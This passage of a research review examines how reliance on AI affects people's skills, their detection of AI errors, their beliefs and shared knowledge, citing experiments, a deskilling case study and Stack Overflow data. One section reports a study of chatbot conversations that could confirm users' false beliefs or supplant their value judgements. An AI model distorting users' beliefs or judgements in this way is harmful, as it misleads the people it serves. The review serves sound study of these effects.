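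The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never used AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never used AI, with no detectable gain even though the tutor had more than doubled practice scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both chatbots a great success.

Other studies suggest that the loss can last for weeks. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which college students researched a topic for a presentation. Forty-five days later, those who had used a chatbot remembered significantly less than those who had studied in traditional ways.

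People can also easily mistake the end of a benefit for a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of workers who produced better writing with AI but showed no improvement when they next worked alone. These workers were harmed only if they did worse than people who had never used AI, as the Turkish students did.

### Novices who learned from AI

Novices can still learn while using AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. According to Tsipursky, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, the agents still worked faster than they had before the assistant was introduced. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains, the opposite of what we would expect if relying on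 AI simply eroded skills.

Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next one. A student who copies a finished solution gets no such feedback. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Another difference is that an agent can reuse a good way of calming an angry customer, whereas the answer to one equation doesn't help a student solve the next. The evidence from breakdowns is less certain than a randomised test of what agents remembered would be, and it comes from one kind of work in one company.

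Medical trainees may benefit too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than doctors who learned without it. The researchers reviewed past records of only six doctors, so a single talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

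### Giving up after ten minutes

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues tested what happens immediately after people lose access to AI. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some could use an assistant based on GPT-5 that had the answers in advance. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more to solve alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension.

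| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first version, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers, so that group likely contained more people who were bad at fractions than the control group did. The improved version used a test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The improved version was also the largest of the three, so 6 points is the best estimate for fractions.

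Lower effort is a natural explanation for the gap, since participants earned the same amount whether they were right or wrong and could skip any problem. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, after which ordinary work feels slow. But even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. Some people may have tried less hard without skipping. The control group may also have been better prepared, because it had just practised on a dozen similar problems, with the correct answer shown after each mistake.

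In the improved version, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. People who had AI but did not use it solved 89%. Not using it is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more determined or more able to begin with. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from the control group, so their score is not good evidence that hints are harmless.

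*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This result has a similar difficulty, because they may have asked for help because they were already finding the puzzles hard.

### Brain activity and basic abilities

Some researchers fear that AI weakens thinking in general. They often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they wrote essays. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the main result was that people who had more outside help showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Cramer (2026) reports in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* that people who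 wrote with AI also did worse in language and behaviour over the four-month experiment.

Liu and colleagues criticise the study for its small sample. Its brain recordings are also hard to interpret, because somebody who lets AI write part of an essay has less to do, so their brain would probably be less active even if they had lost no skill. To show a lasting loss, researchers would need to find that people who had used AI wrote worse essays without it than similar people who had never used it.

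*Brainrot* concludes that relying too much on generative AI increases the risk of cognitive decline. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) are less worried in their review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They distinguish learned skills, such as algebra or flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). They expect people who hand a skill over to AI completely to lose it or never learn it. But research on brain training has found that practising a mental task makes people better at that task and does little for their thinking in general, so losing some practice may do little harm to basic abilities.

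This argument is plausible for adults, but it is inferred from a different kind of study. As Dolan notes, Cash and colleagues leave open whether AI could be more harmful in early childhood. The argument also gives little reason to think people will remain able to notice harm, because that ability often depends on learned skills. For example, a doctor with an excellent memory will still miss an adenoma if they have never learned what one looks like.

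### Do lost skills come back?

Very little is known about whether, or how quickly, people recover skills they lose by relying on AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking AI away, so they cannot say whether the effect lasted an hour or a week. The Norwegian doctors were no worse after the AI phase than before it, but the researchers did not measure their unaided work during that phase, so it is unclear whether they lost skills and recovered or never lost any. The accountants had clearly forgotten how to do some of their work, but the published summary does not include how long they needed to relearn it.

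*AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, argues that a lost skill is in principle the easiest kind of damage to repair, because a hospital can restore the practice that AI displaced. This seems reasonable for a doctor who once had the skill, but one who never acquired it would also need teaching and someone able to teach it. Mori told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

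*AI as Teammate* also describes the loss of an existing skill as the most visible kind, because a person who used to pass an assessment starts to do badly on it. But the decline is visible only if somebody still assesses people without AI. The Polish researchers could look for a drop only because their clinics switched the software off on some days for a trial. A clinic that left it on every day would have had no unaided examinations to count.

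### Are people worse at finding faults?

Finding out what has gone wrong is the skill that matters most for tracing harm, and most of these studies did not test it. Working with fractions, answering exam questions and writing essays are poor substitutes for it. Colonoscopy is closer, since the doctor is looking for something abnormal, but the abnormality is in the patient, not in the AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz is the most direct test. The gap between the groups was larger on questions where programmers had to find and diagnose errors in code than on questions about concepts or about what a piece of code does. We would expect this if people learn to fix errors by making them. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with 26 people in each group, the ranking of the three kinds of question could easily be due to chance. The overall gap in scores is much better supported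 than the claim that fault-finding suffers most.

Another randomised experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), did not find a loss of skill. Participants had to work out the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI. They then answered questions about the task and the cause they had proposed, without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and participants with less education did slightly better. However, the AI users may have been repeating what the AI had told them, because the questions were about the problem they had just worked on. The researchers did not give them a new problem to diagnose, so they describe the benefit as carried over, not learned.

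There is reasonably good evidence that novices can learn less when AI does the work for them, but much weaker evidence that experienced people lose the ability to find faults. If both findings hold up, problems may become clear only with the next generation of workers, as people feared would happen in the automated plants Bainbridge described. None of these experiments has lasted long enough to test this.

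## Do people notice when AI is wrong, or when they have become less able?

An AI system's mistake often does no harm if the user catches it in time. But experiments and one detailed case study suggest that people often miss AI's errors and misjudge their own abilities.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation. A pilot with automation bias might follow a wrong instruction from the flight computer, or overlook a fault because no alarm has sounded.

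The bias is hardest to resist when a system is usually right. Each correct answer gives users more reason to trust the next and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, they get little practice at dealing with faults. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, warns that high accuracy can make doctors more likely to accept the errors that remain.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that imitated a system that had earned its users' trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

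| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, which fits the idea that people need skill to catch errors, but even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions mattered, because every radiologist saw them. The figures are also a poor guide to what happens in hospitals, because users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

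### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, publishing their predictions and methods in advance. The 1,372 participants solved short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Many people think it covered half the lake after 24 days, but the answer is 47.

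In the first experiment, a third of the 359 participants worked alone. The others could consult a version of ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with AI consulted the chatbot only a little over half of the time. If having it available didn't affect their other answers, faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they asked for it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

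When the chatbot was wrong, participants who consulted it followed its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But the 80% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that already tempts people, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the 80%.

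AI also made people more confident. Participants who had AI rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, even though about half of the advice was wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more likely to be correct.

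Shaw and Nave also tested whether circumstances change how people respond to faulty advice. A 30-second time limit made people less accurate with or without AI. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the faulty advice, but they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Some people could therefore recognise bad advice but did not usually try to. Because the money and the feedback came together, it is unclear how much of the difference came from trying harder and how much from learning that this chatbot was unreliable.

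### Doctors with faulty advice

Professionals who know about AI's weaknesses can be misled by its mistakes too. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious mistakes into some of the other group's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the second group scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

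The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. If the other six dropped out, that is a large loss for such a small trial.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded what doctors thought before they saw any advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

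In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so doctors may have kept their answer less often in those 23 cases because the questions were harder.

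Pathologists seemed to do much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which they made diagnoses both with and without AI. They adopted a harmful error from the AI in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. This suggests that the AI rarely misled them, but it doesn't show how good they were at catching its errors, because the 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. The pathologists would have accepted a fifth of the AI's errors if it was wrong 1% of the time, and all of them if it was wrong 0.2% of the time.

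The same difference appears in the dermatology study. Doctors abandoned a right answer in only 3% of all decisions, but in about a third of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. A hospital needs the first figure to know whether AI helps patients, and the second to know whether its doctors would notice a fault in the AI.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Failing to check an answer is different from checking it and missing the error. Skipping a check can be a sensible choice, and Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong so often. For someone who wants to save time or money, a check is worthwhile only if

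p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and catches nine in ten errors, and each uncaught error wastes an hour. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 5.4 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.9 × 60), so users should check. If a better AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a check saves about one minute but takes two, so sensible users will stop checking. But then 2% of answers contain an uncaught error, compared with 1% when people were checking the worse AI.

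Losing skill can also make it sensible to stop checking. If users of the worse AI could catch only three in ten errors, a check would save them 1.8 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. They would stop checking, so every error would get through.

This reasoning can fail when one person does the checking and another bears the loss. A recruiter may save two minutes by skipping a check that would have kept a good applicant from missing out on a job. The reasoning also assumes that users know how often the AI is wrong, but people who have stopped checking may not find out if the AI gets worse.

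Even when everyone wants the right answer, accuracy can conflict with catching the AI's errors. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, and the doctors who used it in 82.6%. The doctors would have been right more often if they had always copied CORA. But then nobody would have rejected any of its wrong answers, and a hospital would have had no disagreements to investigate.

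Failing to check AI advice and being misled despite checking it probably need different remedies. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants seem not to have checked, since money and feedback made them reject faulty advice twice as often. In the dermatology study, doctors had to look at CORA's sources, and some were still misled. Paying those doctors to be careful might help less than giving them better sources or more time to read.

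### Do people know how well they are doing?

People who use AI can also misjudge the quality of their own work. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, asked 246 people to use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. They solved about three more problems than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four.

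In tests like this, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most. *Cognitive Debt*, a review of such research, reports that this pattern disappeared in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. AI users of all abilities overestimated their performance, and those who knew more about AI were more overconfident. People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so the finding that good performers also did so matters more than the size of the error.

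The best-known example of such a misjudgement comes from a 2025 study by the research organisation METR. It asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. As *Cognitive Debt* recounts, the programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. They may have thought they were faster because the work felt easier.

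The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and probably no longer holds. In February 2026, METR reported a similar experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks for which the experiment might have forbidden it.

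The original trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. An employer relying on these programmers' impressions would have concluded that the tool sped them up when it slowed them down. But misjudging speed is different from missing mistakes, and the trial did not test whether the programmers could tell if their skills had changed.

### An accounting firm that did not know what it had forgotten

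Accountants at a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees lost skills to an automated system and did not realise it until the firm took the system away. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstructed what happened from 25 interviews, most of them with the firm's staff and managers. They gave the firm, its software and the people invented names.

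The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over the years a company uses it, which they call depreciation. In this country the tax rules and the accounting rules often give different figures, and somebody has to track the difference from year to year. Small discrepancies can build up into a large one that is hard to trace to its source.

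Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program that calculated the depreciation and produced finished tax reports. The program followed fixed rules and could explain its calculations, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not find that it made mistakes. The firm appointed one accountant to keep up with the rules and train the rest.

These precautions did little. The accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one of them, Amy, often stopped listening during training because the software already took care of everything. The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax office without examining them. When the office had questions, another accountant, Mary, copied and pasted the software's suggested answers. The accountants were still legally responsible for all this work.

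Nobody noticed the loss, mainly because the results were excellent. Errors that used to prompt questions from the tax office disappeared, and the accountants had more time for other work. Managers encouraged training but did not require it, and they never tested whether staff could do the work themselves. An experienced accountant called Sue recalled that "there was no danger" because the software worked.

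In 2015 senior managers decided to move everything to a single accounting system. They did not know how much the old software did. Its replacement had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had kept up with the rules was unhappy with the decision and soon left, taking much of the remaining expertise.

Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheet figures did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. The old software had recorded them automatically, and Amy said the staff had not known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to find the missing amounts and correct the reports.

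Outsiders who had their own reasons to examine the figures exposed the problem. One manager, Carol, who ran the department, also knew the work well enough to recognise it. When she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

Relearning the work was slow. The accountants studied old client files and tried to work out how the program had reached its results. They read tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to change systems, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

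Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle like the one in the five-premise argument. They add that as people's skills fade, doing a task by hand seems harder, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. They also say that good results make managers less likely to insist on training.

The case is limited evidence. The researchers arrived in November 2016, after the software was gone, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before or while they used it. Amy and Mary joined around the time the firm adopted the software, so they may never have fully learned the work. The firm was also chosen for close study because the researchers had found skill loss there, so we can't use it to estimate how common such losses are. The researchers say the accountants relied on the software for seven years, while Scientific American says a decade or more.

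The software had also worked well for the firm for those seven years, and the trouble began only when managers removed it. The case is good evidence that a whole department can lose a skill without noticing, but not that the accountants missed errors in the software. If the program had started to make subtle mistakes, they would have struggled to find them.

### Beliefs that came from a chatbot

People may also lose track of where their beliefs came from. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes "belief offloading" as relying on AI to form, keep or revise a belief. In the full definition, the person adopts the belief because of what the AI wrote, acts on it, and still holds it in later situations.

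In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually identifies with a "posh" group, although their own values might have led them to a cheaper shop. Asking AI for a shop's opening hours would be ordinary cognitive offloading, because it would not create a lasting commitment of this kind.

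Guingrich and colleagues argue that people can offload beliefs to chatbots while still feeling that they are thinking for themselves. If they are right, harm would be harder to trace, because someone who has forgotten that a belief came from a chatbot cannot name the chatbot when the belief leads to a bad decision. Schulte-Hillen's wife similarly could not remember at first that she had taken thalidomide. But the paper is conceptual and does not measure how often people offload beliefs.

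In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used AI to classify about 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' own value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's false belief that someone is persecuting them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged.

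| What the conversation could distort | Share of conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm, and the researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards. Severe cases were rare, but a service with millions of users would still produce many of them.

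Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's judgements or sent its messages, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Only some users leave ratings, so their ratings may not represent everyone's views. Still, a company that looked for harm by counting complaints would probably miss users who had been misled about the facts.

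## What happens to shared knowledge when everyone asks the same systems?

A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system does less damage if a colleague rejects that answer. Groups catch mistakes this way when their members get information from different places and so tend to make different mistakes. If everyone asks the same systems, they may all make the same mistake. They may also stop adding to the shared knowledge that would help them recognise it.

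### Why independent opinions matter

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a drug is causing a rash, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that everyone copies one adviser who is right 80% of the time. Each person is right more often than before, but the group is right less often, only 80% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, nobody dissents. When the majority of the independent group was wrong, more than 40 people would almost always still have the right answer, and any of them could ask the group to reconsider.

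The group loses most of its advantage long before everyone copies:

| People who copy the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 101 | 80% |

If 20 people copy the adviser and it is wrong, the other 81 people overcome those 20 wrong votes only about a third of the time. If 30 people copy, the others hardly ever do.

The example overstates how accurate a majority of independent people would be, because in practice people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools, so their mistakes overlap. Copying an adviser who was right 99% of the time would also beat the majority, which was right 98% of the time. But nobody would object in the 1% of cases where the adviser was wrong, so the group would need another way to find those errors.

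### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

Many people already use more than one AI system. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveyed about 30,900 developers in 2026. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that 75% used AI models from Anthropic and 74% used models from OpenAI, so at least 49% used both. Comparing two systems' answers helps catch errors only if the systems make different errors.

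In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. They studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

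Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them with different designs. If that pattern continues, better AI will make fewer errors, but checking one system's answers against another's will be less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test of legal knowledge, found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

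Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends partly on how tempting the wrong answers are. Strangers can all give the same wrong answer to the lily-pad puzzle, for example. Whatever the reason two systems share an error, a user can't catch it by comparing their answers. But the reason affects the remedy, because a question that misleads AI systems may also mislead a human reviewer.

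AI models can also share mistakes in their forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

The 0.77 probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro measured error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so two unbiased forecasters who both give a 70% chance of rain will have identical errors if it stays dry.

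Similar judgements can do harm even when every firm chooses its own AI system. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not a count of errors. But a good applicant whom most models undervalued would have trouble getting an interview. If no firm hired that applicant, none could discover the mistake by seeing them do well at a competitor.

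### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

AI systems also produce similar work when there is no right answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which code written by a language model was less varied than the code it had learned from, and changing the model's settings did not solve the problem.

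People who write with AI may therefore produce similar work too. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) note that people who used AI in Kosmyna's experiment wrote similar essays. But similar essays don't prove that the writers had come to think alike, since the chatbot may have supplied the wording.

Spiro looked for a change in what people believed, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over the next few months, the site's forecasts moved towards the answers that AI would later give, but no more than we would expect as people learned what was likely to happen.

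This was a weak test, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good at forecasting. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of the best AI model in the study, so they had little reason to copy it. People who know less about a subject might be easier to influence.

People can also pick up AI's mistakes without using AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. A reader who finds the same claim in two newspapers would normally take this as some confirmation, but both reporters may have asked the same chatbot.

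### A model of knowledge collapse

People also need general knowledge to recognise when something is wrong. Thalidomide's effects stood out partly because doctors knew how rare phocomelia normally was. Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how AI could make people stop producing general knowledge.

In the model, knowledge is either general, such as how a disease works, or context-specific, such as one patient's symptoms. People need both to make good decisions, and they learn some of both when they study a problem. But their reward comes from solving their own problem. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, while most of the benefit of explaining the fix in public goes to other people. So people put in less effort than would be best for everyone.

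When AI gives people accurate advice about their own problems, they have much less reason to study those problems themselves. They are better off at first, because they get good answers with less work. But they also add less to general knowledge, which makes everyone's later decisions worse.

General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

X(t+1) = 1 / [S + 1 / (X(t) + c)]

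*X* is the precision of general knowledge, defined as one divided by the variance of people's errors, so a higher *X* means smaller errors. Human effort adds *c* to *X*. The world then changes, which adds *S* to the variance. For example, new diseases appear and old advice goes out of date.

Suppose *S* is 0.1, and a general prediction counts as good if it is within one unit of the truth. *X* then settles at a level that depends on how much knowledge people add:

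| Knowledge added each period (*c*) | Level at which *X* settles | Good general predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 59% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that general knowledge can persist even when people put in much less effort. Cutting *c* by 90%, from 5 to 0.5, lowers the share of good predictions by only 13 percentage points. Any steady contribution, however small, keeps *X* above zero. Even if people stopped contributing when *X* was 5, the share of good predictions would take three periods to fall to 84% and eight to fall to 68%.

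Knowledge therefore collapses completely only if people's effort keeps falling as knowledge falls. In the model, this can happen because context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor who does not understand a disease can do little with a list of symptoms. As general knowledge declines, people gain less by studying their own cases, so they study less and general knowledge declines further.

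Whether this spiral takes *X* all the way to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Suppose *X* is already close to zero and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it is roughly *S* × *X*², so that falls to about a quarter. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of *X*, so it falls by only about 29%. If people then cut their effort by more than three quarters, they no longer do enough to maintain even the smaller stock of knowledge, and it keeps shrinking.

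That requires an elasticity of effort above 4, meaning that effort falls by more than 4% for each 1% fall in the reward. A 10% smaller reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third, which is a very strong response. In the paper's notation, effort *e* costs *e*^α/α and the condition is α − 1 < 1/4.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how elastic real people's effort is. They expect it to be less elastic in fields such as medicine, where everyone must complete some minimum training. Volunteers who answer strangers' questions can stop whenever they like, so their effort may be more elastic. If that is right, shared knowledge is more likely to collapse on a public forum than in the medical profession.

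A high elasticity makes collapse possible but not certain. If AI's accuracy is below a threshold, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the threshold, general knowledge falls to zero however much the society starts with. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it at any finite accuracy.

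### How realistic are the model's assumptions?

In the basic model, AI does not produce general knowledge, but it already does so in mathematics, where computers can check its proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues also study a version with "synthetic data", which AI generates without human effort, and find that this data prevents complete collapse. In the numerical example, AI that added 0.5 each period would keep *X* at 2 even if people added nothing, and AI that added 5 would fully replace what people add.

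They expect synthetic data to work best where answers can be checked automatically. A computer can check a proof, but nobody can learn whether a new drug harms babies without collecting evidence about babies. AI may therefore replace less human effort in fields where people trace harm than in mathematics.

AI could also help people pool what they know, for instance by finding the same complaint in thousands of scattered reports. In the model, better pooling always helps. But once the pool is large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the level of AI accuracy that society can withstand by only about the same amount. Pooling would therefore have to improve exponentially to keep up with steady gains in accuracy.

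The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge is harder to defend. A driver who cannot read a map can still follow a satnav. If AI supplied both kinds of knowledge, people might still make good decisions after losing most of their own knowledge, so the model may overstate the damage to everyday decisions. It may also understate the damage to people's ability to tell when the AI is wrong, because the people in the model always know how accurate their AI is.

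These doubts also apply to the policy that follows from the model. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary ban on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The cap would make some people's advice worse to protect them from a collapse that may not happen. The summary also recommends larger and better-connected communities for sharing knowledge, which would reduce the risk without making anyone's advice worse.

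### Fewer public questions

Stack Overflow provides the clearest evidence that people share less of what they learn. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these figures from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
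| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions has fallen by 99% since ChatGPT came out. The true drop is probably a little steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete older ones.

AI did not cause the whole decline, since the number of questions had already almost halved between 2014 and November 2022. Hostile moderators, whom many users also blame according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, cannot easily explain why the decline became so much faster after ChatGPT appeared. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study that found a 25% fall in activity within six months, with the largest drops for the most widely used programming languages. AI had the most examples to learn from in those languages, so we would expect it to replace the site there first.

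Losing questions matters less if people had already answered them many times. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) studied questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline was concentrated in easier topics on which the site already had plenty of material. Stack Overflow makes a similar point in a reply to predictions of its death, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI's answers.

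This defence has weakened as the number of questions has fallen. The 969 questions from September 2026 are less than 1% of the total for November 2022. Even if all 969 were difficult, the number of difficult questions must have fallen too, unless fewer than 1% of the earlier questions were difficult.

According to *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), the people who used to write most of the answers wrote far fewer after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly asked questions asked fewer but answered more. The experienced answerers may have lost interest, or there may have been fewer questions for them to answer.

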